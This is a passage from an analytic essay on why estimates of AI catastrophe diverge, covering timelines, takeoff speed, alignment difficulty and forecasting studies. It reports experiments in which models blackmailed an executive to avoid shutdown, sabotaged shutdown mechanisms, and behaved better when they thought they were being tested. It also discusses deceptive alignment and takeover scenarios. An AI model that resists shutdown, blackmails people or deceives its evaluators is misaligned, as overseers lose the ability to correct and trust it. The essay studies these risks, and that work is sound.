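| One superforecaster, product and direct estimate | 0.4% and 15% | 5.5 units |
| *For comparison* | 5% and 95% | 8.5 units |

The superforecaster's case shows that the shift can be very large for some people. Estimates from members of the public may shift even more easily. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited a finding that people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the survey asked for odds instead of percentages. The commenter wondered whether experts would be affected too. People who have argued about AI risk for years probably have steadier views than survey respondents, but few of them have published the same estimate in both formats.

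Even if Carlsmith had ignored his own instructions and judged each premise in isolation, that mistake could explain only part of the gap between his estimate and 95%. His lowest answers are 40%, and the chance that all six premises are true can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. His answers therefore allow at most a 40% chance that all six are true, however closely the premises are linked. Reaching 95% would require different beliefs about the premises, or a high chance of catastrophe by routes that don't depend on them.

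Soares does have different beliefs about the premises. He reached 69% and 77% using Carlsmith's own lists, which make catastrophe depend on every premise. That format should have lowered his estimates, so it can't explain why they differ from Carlsmith's. The reverse test would be for Carlsmith to estimate the chance of survival from a list of things that must all go right. When Soares showed him such a list, Carlsmith said he would like to think more about what version he could endorse and what probabilities he would give it.

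## How much depends on timelines and the speed of takeoff?

Timelines can affect a p(doom) in two ways. If the question has a deadline, shorter timelines make dangerous AI more likely to exist before it. Shorter timelines also give people less time to prepare, whatever the deadline. Timelines is a separate premise in Carlsmith's argument, so the deadline effect is easy to remove.

### If everyone expected APS systems by 2070

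Suppose everyone were certain that developers will be able to build APS systems by 2070. The reviewers' probabilities for the later premises already assume this, so we only need to change each person's answer for Timelines to 100%. Carlsmith's total then rises from 5.1% to 7.9%, and the product of Kokotajlo's answers rises from 43.5% to 56.6%. The ratio between the two figures falls from 8.5 to 7.2, so most of the gap remains.

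Fixing Timelines makes a larger difference across the eight people compared earlier. The ratio of the highest product to the lowest falls from 108 to 42, because Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner had given Timelines only 30% and 25%. But about four fifths of the range remains on a logarithmic scale.

Reviewers who gave similar answers for Timelines also ended up far apart:

| Chance of APS systems by 2070 | Stated overall probability of catastrophe |
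|---|---|
| 65% | Carlsmith 5%, Nanda 9%, Lifland 30% |
| 75–77% | Thorstad 0.00002%, Levinstein 12%, Kokotajlo 65% |
| 85–90% | Anonymous software engineer 2%, Soares 77% |

Even if two people are both certain that APS systems will arrive by 2070, their estimates can differ because they expect different amounts of time to prepare. One might expect the systems in 2030 and the other in 2060. Suppose they agree that the chance of catastrophe is 40% if the systems arrive in 2030 and 10% if they arrive in 2060. Someone who puts 80% on 2030 and 20% on 2060 will give a total of 34%, while someone with the reverse weights will give 16%.

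Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, was optimistic partly because he expected highly capable but less dangerous AI to come well before APS systems, giving people more experience and better tools by the time they needed them. He also asked how much of the risk a few extra decades of technical work could remove, and how much was bad luck that nobody could do much about. Longer timelines help only with the part that technical work can remove.

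### Forecasts and risk estimates from the same people

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Both dates were more than a year earlier than in the previous update, mainly because the length of programming tasks that AI can complete was growing faster than the two forecasters had expected.

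In August the AI Futures Project published another update, which relied more on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.2-fold, the same calculation would give spring 2029.

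These forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecast dates could be too early if regulators slow development. But if the dates are about right, a deadline of 2070 excludes very little, and the choice of deadline matters mostly for short-term estimates such as Christiano's one-year figure.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's median dates are only two years apart, but Kokotajlo's published risk figure is 70% (from 2023) and Lifland's is 35% (from 2022). The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years. With several colleagues, the two also wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with one ending in which AI kills nearly everyone and another in which a short slowdown saves humanity. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland said that none of the co-authors thought the people in the hopeful ending could be very confident of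 success, but that the co-authors disagreed about how likely success was. They had also tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but had trouble finding realistic geopolitics that would allow it.

Some people at AI companies have short timelines and moderate estimates. According to the AI Futures Project's April update, some company researchers expect automated AI research even sooner than its own forecasters do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI that can design and develop its own successor could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Yet Amodei's risk estimate is 25% and Hubinger's is over 10%. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of Kokotajlo with Lifland, because Anthropic's statement is not a personal forecast from either man.

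Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%, so he presumably thinks that AI capable of one might exist by late 2027. But even if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, he puts the chance of takeover at roughly 50%, far below Yudkowsky's near certainty.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on takeoff

People who agree on when powerful AI will arrive may still disagree about how quickly it will go from useful to overwhelming. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces this dispute to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky and predicted a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution. Christiano defended a faster but still fairly smooth transition in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky answered the essay section by section in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano directly. MIRI (2021)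 published the transcript that November.

Christiano expects very powerful AI to arrive before incredibly powerful AI. Developers compete to make their systems useful, so if an ability is hugely valuable, somebody will build an expensive and clumsy version as early as possible. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, half that money would probably have been enough six months earlier to train one that could transform the economy. Its owner would have made extraordinary profits during those six months.

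Christiano also proposed counting a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff is very fast by historical standards. He told the AXRP podcast in 2021 that he expected one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would say there was a good chance that the gap would be only a month.

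In the exchange, Yudkowsky predicted that the economy would keep growing at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. He accepts that earlier and weaker systems will exist, but he doubts that a system with 95% of the technology will have even 10% of the impact. He compares this to chimpanzees, which have most of the machinery of a human brain but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also expects laws and bureaucracy to keep the earlier systems from changing much. For example, an AI that could build houses cheaply would face the same rules that stop people from building them now.

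Christiano responds to the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, whereas engineers will be. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still proves that a small change in design can unlock a huge range of abilities at once. He is right that such a jump is possible, but human evolution is weak evidence that engineers will skip the half-capable intermediate versions, because a company could sell those and evolution had no reason to produce them.

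### What a slower takeoff makes possible

A slower takeoff gives people more chances to correct mistakes. Suppose developers need six months to notice a dangerous fault, understand it and train a replacement. A takeoff that lasts a month leaves no time for a correction, while one that lasts three years leaves time for six. If each correction has an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that all six fail is about 12%. But if they would all fail for the same reason, six attempts are hardly better than one.

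A slower takeoff also leaves more time for warning shots. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to hide 95% of what it is doing would behave itself until it could hide everything, and that this might take only hours. Its operators might even take its good behavior in the meantime as a success. In a takeoff that lasts years, many systems of intermediate ability would be in use, and some would probably misjudge their chances of going undetected and get caught.

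Speed also affects whether one AI system can overpower all the others. If capability, measured in something like research output, doubles every year, a developer with a three-month lead is only 19% ahead of its nearest rival, but if it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable.

### Aschenbrenner's two routes to doom

In 2021, Aschenbrenner was optimistic that misaligned AI could be corrected, unless there was a "foom", a sudden takeoff that leaves one system far ahead of everything else, or a long deception by many AI systems that all go wrong in the same way. Otherwise he expected competition to contain a misaligned AI, just as it contains powerful countries and companies with objectionable goals, and he thought governments could fire missiles at its data centres if necessary.

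He found the deception route implausible because the systems would have to appear harmless throughout testing and then for years of use, while people gradually gave them control of rival armed forces. American and Chinese military AI would be built to fight each other, so it would take an extreme failure for them to cooperate against humans.

Carlsmith replied in the margins that humans can lose power without any single AI winning it. He imagined equally powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They hold one another in check, but none has human welfare as a goal, and people can no longer compete with any of them. The systems can all be misaligned without coordinating, because if nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everybody who builds one will build a misaligned one.

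Carlsmith also didn't expect people to hand over all the power voluntarily. An AI that copied itself onto the internet and started making money might become one more problem that the world fails to deal with. He agreed that a slower takeoff with many competing systems offered some comfort, because humans could bargain with systems that were not yet too powerful. For him, the crux is whether people can still compete using the tools they can actually control. Aschenbrenner's examples of China and Amazon don't settle this, since both are made up of humans and depend on them.

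Aschenbrenner's view of takeoff speed has changed. In *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series, he argued that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He still thought people could solve alignment, but warned that things could easily go wrong during such a rapid change. Although this takeoff would not be instantaneous and several companies might go through it together, by his 2021 reasoning the faster pace should have raised his estimate considerably. His old 0.5% is therefore a poor guide to what he believes now.

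### Is AI research already accelerating itself?

Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average but keeps growing if each produces 1.001. Near such a threshold, a tiny change in design can greatly change the outcome. Researchers have recently tried to measure how close AI research is to one.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one that continues without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Better AI raises research productivity, which raises algorithmic efficiency (the capability that developers get from a given amount of training computation), which makes AI better again. The acceleration sustains itself if

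(efficiency gained from research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1,

where each term is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another.

Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so the first term is set to 1. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. An estimated 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research productivity by another 1%, or about 15% per point. The actual gain since coding agents appeared is roughly estimated at 9%.

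At that rate, each 1% improvement in efficiency leads to another 0.6%, then about 0.3%, and so on, for a total of around 2.4%. So even feedback well below the threshold could eventually more than double the speed of progress. Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9% has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The 9% is very uncertain because nobody has a good measure of how much AI helps researchers. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported about 4 times for its Mythos Preview model. The AI Futures Project's August update also considers a METR study that found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, an estimate METR itself thought was too low. AI companies have also published almost nothing about what share of their research budgets they spend running AI models.

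Even if AI crossed the threshold, people could still disagree about how quickly progress would accelerate. If a 1% rise in efficiency makes new improvements come 1.1% faster, counting all the feedback, then doubling efficiency raises its growth rate by only 7%. If they come 2% faster, the growth rate doubles as well. Growth would keep accelerating on its own in both cases, but in the first it could take years to become dramatic. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the threshold needn't fall at any particular level of capability, and that research can be fast without being self-amplifying. Rapid progress alone is therefore not evidence for Yudkowsky's picture.

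An acceleration could also stop. Suppose training a model involves two equally costly processes, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half, then stops falling until somebody improves the other process. Experiments may still need scarce chips, and AI may improve mainly at research tasks whose answers are easy to check. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that bottlenecks like these will make progress look more linear than exponential. Two contributors to the Cunningham paper, writing for METR (2026), are less confident. They say that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

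So far the evidence modestly favours Christiano's prediction that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it became great at it. Yudkowsky answered that the mediocre stage might last a month or even an hour. Anthropic's staff estimated the speed-up from AI at 1.25 times in one survey and 4 times in another seven months later. Even if the staff exaggerate, the mediocre stage has lasted much longer than a month.

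The wider economy is less informative. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction that growth will stay on trend until the end, but it could also fit the years before the four-year doubling that Christiano predicts. If AI research accelerated sharply while the economy barely changed, that would count against Christiano.

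*AI 2027* forecast about a year between the automation of coding and superintelligence. By August 2026 the forecasters judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. They had also slowed the takeoff in their forecasting model somewhat, because developers need time to train new AI systems before they can benefit from better algorithms.

### A slow takeoff can still end badly

Christiano's own default picture of failure is slow. He imagines 10 billion people living alongside perhaps 100 billion human-level AI systems that do almost all the work. People keep delegating because nobody else can work as efficiently as the AI systems, and they understand less and less of what is happening. He compares humanity to a rich man who gives his staff instructions and finds that nothing ever happens. By the time people want to reverse course, they would need the help of the same systems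 they want to replace.

This is compatible with high estimates, such as Christiano's 2023 estimate of a 46% chance that the future is irreversibly ruined. In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in 2027 but doesn't kill people until 2030, because it first makes sure it can survive without them. Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, has given a p(doom) of 70%.

Yudkowsky's near certainty of catastrophe doesn't depend on a fast takeoff either. In the 2021 exchange he granted, for the sake of argument, that relatively crude AI might double the world economy over four years before anyone built dangerous AGI, but he said everyone would still die.

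Disagreement about takeoff speed can explain only part of the gap. A person's estimate is an average of the risk in a fast takeoff and the risk in a slow one, weighted by how likely they think each is. If Carlsmith and Yudkowsky disagreed only about speed, both of their estimates would lie between the same two risks, so the risk in a slow takeoff would be at most about 8% (Carlsmith's 2021 figure with the date fixed) and the risk in a fast one would be close to 100%. Aschenbrenner held roughly this view in 2021. But Yudkowsky expects a slow takeoff to be fatal too, so he and Carlsmith would still be far apart if they knew that takeoff would take years.

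## How much depends on how hard alignment is and how well people respond?

Yudkowsky expects even a slow takeoff to kill everyone because he doubts that people would use the extra time to solve alignment. The problem might be too hard to solve in time, and even if it is manageable, companies and governments might handle it badly. Some people who take AI risk seriously expect only one of these problems, while those who expect both usually have a very high p(doom).

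### The case that alignment is very hard

Yudkowsky made the case in *AGI Ruin*, and he and Soares rewrote it for the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument begins with the claim that training an AI system to behave well does not give it the goals its trainers intend.

Evolution is their main example. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but instead of wanting as many descendants as possible, humans ended up wanting things like sex and sweet food, which used to help them reproduce. Once people were clever enough, they invented contraception and artificial sweeteners.

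Training an AI system also selects for behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. Suppose developers train a robot to paint a barn red. The book's website suggests that it might come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours. Any of these motives would lead it to paint the barn, but a far more capable robot could satisfy them in ways that have nothing to do with barns.

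Yudkowsky thinks abilities will carry over to new situations better than good goals will. False beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which training corrects. But if a wrong goal leads to the right behaviour in every training example, training won't correct it. The rewards are also unreliable, because human raters make predictable mistakes and a system can earn a high rating by deceiving them.

The second claim is that methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones. Developers can't let a system kill people and then penalise it, so they have to train it while it is harmless and hope that it still behaves well once it is dangerous. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bensinger compares them to a ruler who gives his general only one new soldier a day. Eventually the army is big enough for a coup, and earlier tests of the general's loyalty may not show what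 he will do then. Even if the ruler could read the general's mind and stop him from thinking about coups, that fix would have to keep working once a coup could succeed.

Deception especially worries Yudkowsky because a system that pretends to share its developers' goals can hide its other faults. He roughly estimates that if deception appears about as early as a typical alignment problem, about half of superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after systems have started to deceive people.

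Another approach is to make AI *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down even if its goals are wrong. But instrumental convergence gives a system a reason to resist, since it can't achieve its goals once it is off. Yudkowsky compares this approach to training a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold for the training problems, but he expects it to break on new ones.

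Finally, people can't try again after the first critical failure. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of the book of the same name, Adler compares alignment to landing a spacecraft on Mars. Engineers can only approximate the landing conditions beforehand, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they failed to anticipate something. People could build another lander, but if an AI system strong enough to kill everyone turns out to be misaligned, nobody will be left to build a better one. A careful developer can't just wait, either. Yudkowsky argues that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

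Yudkowsky and Soares base their prediction of near-certain doom on more than the evolution example. It also depends on some problems staying hidden until a system has reflected on its goals at length or has built other AI systems. If every problem appeared early and had an easy solution, they write, they would say only that "if any fool builds it, everyone dies". Collier complains in *More Was Possible* that their book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a friendlier review, praises the discussion of evolution but notes that it leaves out several ways the comparison fails.

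### Christiano's reply

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepts a lot of this. He thinks AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in a sudden coup. He also agrees that training a system to maximise a reward doesn't generally make it want the reward, and that no existing alignment plan is especially likely to work without many changes.

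Christiano also agrees that people have to succeed on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can already study small-scale versions of alignment failures, including deception. If they never solve deception, they will fail whatever else they do, but if they solve it, they can then study the problems it was hiding. He therefore doesn't think hidden problems change the overall odds very much.

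He thinks AI training is more like animal breeding than natural selection, because developers can shape AI deliberately. He thinks that if people had bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, they would quite likely be friendly, at least across the range of behaviour we see today. Breeding might still fail at abilities far beyond that range. He also expects developers to keep training AI as it gradually becomes more capable, so its alignment wouldn't have to hold through one enormous jump in ability.

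People were still arguing about this when the book came out. *Contra Collier on IABIED* argues that watching a weaker AGI try to take over and fail might be informative, but wouldn't give anyone experience with an AI that can succeed. A commenter replied that the central question is whether gradual progress gives people more than one try. Strictly speaking, it doesn't, because some system has to be the first that could take over, but people can still learn a lot from earlier systems if they closely resemble that one. Bensinger expects important differences in the AI and in the options open to it.

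Christiano also hopes that AI will help with alignment research. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research, he expects it to speed up alignment research greatly too, and he thinks people can usually check an idea much more easily than they can come up with it. Bensinger, partly paraphrasing a colleague at MIRI, expects almost no progress from this. He argues that an AI assistant might be stumped, send researchers in unproductive directions or be confidently wrong, and that one clever enough to do better may also notice that helping is not in its interest.

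Bensinger's list leaves out the kind of assistant Christiano has in mind, which suggests ideas, spots problems with them and proposes changes while supervised by people who can check its work. Bensinger's underlying objection is that alignment requires a new understanding of how intelligence works, which he doesn't think humans and weak AI systems will reach together.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside an AI system. Yudkowsky argues that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He also argues that knowing one system is planning to kill people doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger one that isn't. Christiano agrees that interpretability is hard, but thinks Yudkowsky is too pessimistic about a field he doesn't know well. He says that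 showing one technique won't solve the whole problem is different from showing that research on it won't help.

None of this leads Christiano to conclude that alignment is easy. He thinks society has put very little effort into the problem so far, so the failures to date are weak evidence about how hard it is. MIRI failed to find a precise description of a corrigible agent, but he thinks MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. In the comments on his 2023 estimates, he listed some of the things he found unclear:

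- whether *deceptive alignment* occurs, meaning that a system behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other goals later;
- whether models that learn to answer easy questions honestly will also answer hard ones honestly; and
- how much intellectual work AI systems will do before they are able to take over.

Christiano had little sympathy for people who were confident that the risk is real and hard to fix, or for people who were confident that it isn't. His probability of takeover was 22% at the time, and he suggested that doubling it, to 44%, might be reasonable for someone who did feel sure the risk would be hard to fix. To reach 95%, someone would have to think the problem is much harder than Christiano did, or have much less faith in the people working on it.

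### MacAskill's case for partial success

MacAskill has given a range of 1–40% for takeover and, on a podcast, a lower one of 1–10%. He thinks evolution shows that training can have unexpected results, but he considers it a poor guide to how hard alignment is because developers, unlike evolution, are trying to produce particular goals. They can test a system in a wide range of situations, including ones meant to provoke bad behaviour. They can also adjust its behaviour in detail, look inside it for warning signs, and train it away from wanting power, a desire that evolution strongly rewarded.

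He also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares skip the most important period, between today's systems and superintelligence. In that period, he argues, people can align an AI slightly below human level, then use it to help align the next one, and so on. Bensinger answers that a slower approach would help only as much as ten years instead of one would help alchemists turn lead into gold.

Imperfect alignment might also be enough to prevent a takeover. MacAskill suggests that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could still dislike risk, and might prefer a bargain with humans to a takeover that could fail. Bensinger objects that seizing power may be the less risky choice, because humans might otherwise build a less cautious rival AI. He also thinks an AI system is very unlikely to value keeping promises for its own sake, so it would have no reason to honour a bargain once it could win.

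Partial success at alignment could matter even after a takeover. Christiano thinks people's chances of surviving one depend mainly on whether AI systems care about humans a little. Yudkowsky once warned about near misses, such as an AI that values love and happiness but not music or freedom. He says, in a comment that Bensinger quotes, that present methods are too poor for developers to get even that close.

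MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that all the alignment work people could do, with AI help and extra time, won't be enough. One reader asked in response how anyone can be confident that it will be. Both questions are fair and count against extreme confidence, but they don't help in choosing between a 5% and a 40% probability of catastrophe.

### Experiments on existing systems

Experiments so far have given both sides of the disagreement something to cite. In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in a simulated company and gave them access to its email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown. In another set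 of runs, Claude blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, but only 6.5% when it wrote that it was a test.

Pessimists see the blackmail as what instrumental convergence predicts, and they take the gap between 55% and 6.5% as a sign that a system may behave better in tests than in real use. Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks ordinary training will probably produce aligned AI, argues that the models were confused about what people wanted from them. He cites research at Google DeepMind, but it seems to be about a different experiment.

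In that experiment, the non-profit Palisade Research gave models maths problems and told them to allow a shutdown if one came. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. When Neel Nanda and a colleague at DeepMind explicitly told the models that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems, the sabotage stopped. But Palisade later reported that several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with a shutdown even when explicitly told not to, in some cases up to 97% of the time.

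The DeepMind result supports Bentham's Bulldog, since a clearer instruction was enough to fix the behaviour. But Bensinger expects this kind of local fix to fail. He complains that developers suppress bad behaviour without understanding its cause, and that their safeguards can then break when a user switches to Portuguese.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. This fits the claim that training can change a system in ways nobody intended. But Yudkowsky called the result possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that a model's good qualities are linked.

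All these models were too weak to take over the world, which limits what we can conclude from the experiments. Bentham's Bulldog argued in 2025 that nobody had seen models plan a takeover in their written reasoning, and asked why they would suddenly start later. Yudkowsky answers that a system will not seriously consider a takeover until it expects to succeed. If he is right, we should expect no such plans from weak models, so their absence barely counts against his view.

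### Would people respond well enough?

Soares thinks people will fail at alignment if it takes longer than the time between one developer building a sufficiently capable AGI and somebody deploying one, even if it isn't extraordinarily hard. He compares hoping that it will be easy enough to hoping that new software won't have bugs. He expects people in that period to behave more like the soldiers in *Catch-22*, who all blunder, than those in *Saving Private Ryan*, who honourably do their duty.

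His main evidence is the response to COVID-19, which he calls a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics. He predicted in 2021 that governments would still fail to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though only a handful of academics were defending it. AI has far more powerful defenders, because businesses expect enormous profits from it.

Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but he thinks people sometimes overreact to danger, as they did to nuclear accidents much smaller than COVID. A similar suspicion of new technology might protect people from AI even if they don't understand the risk well. Carlsmith imagines a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before people stop it by turning off the whole internet. He would then expect research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres.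 Soares doubts that such a disaster would stop at 50 million deaths.

Subtle warning signs would be easier to ignore than dramatic ones. Carlsmith doubts that the head of an AI company who saw a system's plan to kill everyone would just retrain the system until it stopped making such plans, but he is less sure what would happen if the signs were subtler.

Bensinger points to how companies already behave. Researchers spent years debating whether a superintelligence could escape from a computer with no internet connection, and then companies rushed to connect their strongest systems to the internet. He says companies also abandon their safety commitments as soon as keeping them becomes inconvenient. He asks people who expect AI to transform alignment research what result would convince them that it isn't working, and whether governments would still have time to act.

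Yudkowsky also complains that AGI developers put too little effort into finding flaws in their plans. He says that engineers check an ordinary bridge more carefully, and that a civilisation that was going to survive would have a plan by now. Christiano doubts that successful projects usually have the kind of plan Yudkowsky is looking for.

He shares much of the pessimism about institutions, though. In 2019 he thought it was about 50–50 whether humanity would rise to the challenge of a new, very high-stakes problem, and COVID lowered his confidence. Yet his probability of takeover is far below Yudkowsky's or Soares's, so distrust of institutions alone doesn't make someone nearly certain of takeover. In 2022 he thought that governments restricting access to powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he considered it much more likely than Yudkowsky considered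 humanity's survival.

MacAskill's lower estimate doesn't depend on trusting AI companies either. Bensinger first thought MacAskill expected the companies to be careful and competent. Shlegeris objected that, as he understood it, MacAskill considered them reckless but was still more hopeful about the outcome. MacAskill confirmed that Bensinger had misunderstood him in the ways Shlegeris and others described.

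How people talk about the risk might also affect the response. MacAskill once tried to persuade someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, but that person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development and considered that hopeless. He worries that the book will leave other readers with the same impression. *Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten article, observes that each side believes its own position and also thinks it makes better publicity. The moderates want to stay on good terms with industry, academia and government, while MIRI thinks the public may be ready to act if somebody presents the case plainly.

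### When alignment is moderately hard

An invented example shows how judgments about alignment and about society combine. In it, a good response means that developers slow down when they find serious problems and governments make their competitors slow down too. Anna puts the chance of a good response at 80%, and Ben puts it at 20%.

| Alignment is | Risk with a good response | Risk with a poor response | Anna's estimate | Ben's estimate |
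|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| Moderately hard | 10% | 90% | 26% | 74% |
| Extremely hard | 80% | 99% | 84% | 95% |

If Anna and Ben agree that alignment is easy, they will both give low estimates, and if they agree that it is extremely hard, they will both give high ones. But if they agree that it is moderately hard, Ben's estimate will be nearly three times Anna's, even though they have no technical disagreement.

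The bottom row assumes that people eventually build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prevent that by enforcing a global halt, which would lower the risk however hard alignment is. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the fewer kinds of response they expect to work. MacAskill thinks many technical and political measures would each help a little, while Yudkowsky and Soares think those measures would make little difference without a halt.

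Someone can expect alignment to be hard and still give a low probability of catastrophe. The anonymous software engineer who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave Alignment difficulty 80%, slightly more than Kokotajlo did, but their total was only 2%, mainly because they gave High-impact failures 10%. If they had given it 90%, as Kokotajlo did, and kept their other answers, their total would have been about 20%.

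The same engineer gave a 90% chance that humanity would lose power if failures on that scale happened. They therefore seem to agree with Soares that a trillion-dollar disaster would probably come too late to help, but they are much more hopeful that people will learn from smaller ones.

The difficulty of alignment may also affect how well people respond, because a harder problem could produce more failures for them to notice. A commenter on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* suggested that companies may have to solve some alignment problems before they can sell their products, since nobody could use an AI-run power grid that kept acting unsafely. Christiano thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. Deceptive AI would make this more likely, because customers would see nothing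 wrong with the product.

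## What have studies of the disagreement found?

The comparisons so far rely on estimates and arguments that people chose to publish. Researchers have also studied the disagreement directly by having people with opposing views debate for months, surveying AI experts, and comparing the arguments of guests on a podcast. Most of this work compares people who worry about AI with people who don't, so it is only indirect evidence of why people who take the risk seriously disagree with each other.

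### Two attempts at persuasion

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war, though the gap was much wider for AI. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore reflect a general difference in outlook.

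Neither group persuaded the other much, and people soon suggested reasons. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought many participants had hardly come across the arguments about AI before and might not have been able to absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant said that people contributed less as the tournament went on. Another said they hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

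FRI responded with a smaller, more intensive study, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). In April and May 2023, 22 people debated AI risk for eight weeks. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction in the tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom FRI expected to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views.

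| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but only from 8.4 to 7.7 units in base-2 log-odds, and even that may have had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, cited policy responses to AI, because regulators and the public had begun to react to GPT-4 during those weeks. Only one of the six mentioned learning something that bears on the argument itself, which was how often other species have died out since humans arose.

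FRI defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI systems permanently rule over billions of comfortable people would not count, although it could satisfy all six of Carlsmith's premises. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because they had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to takeover, so they hadn't necessarily become more optimistic.

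Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups stayed so far apart. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, the two groups gave similar lists. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned side left out one argument. The sceptics had argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong, while a concerned participant had argued that *survival* requires many things to go right. The same difference in framing separates Carlsmith's list from Soares's. But the sceptics understood the other main arguments, about alignment, instrumental convergence and commercial pressure, and those hardly moved them either.

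### What would change people's minds by 2030?

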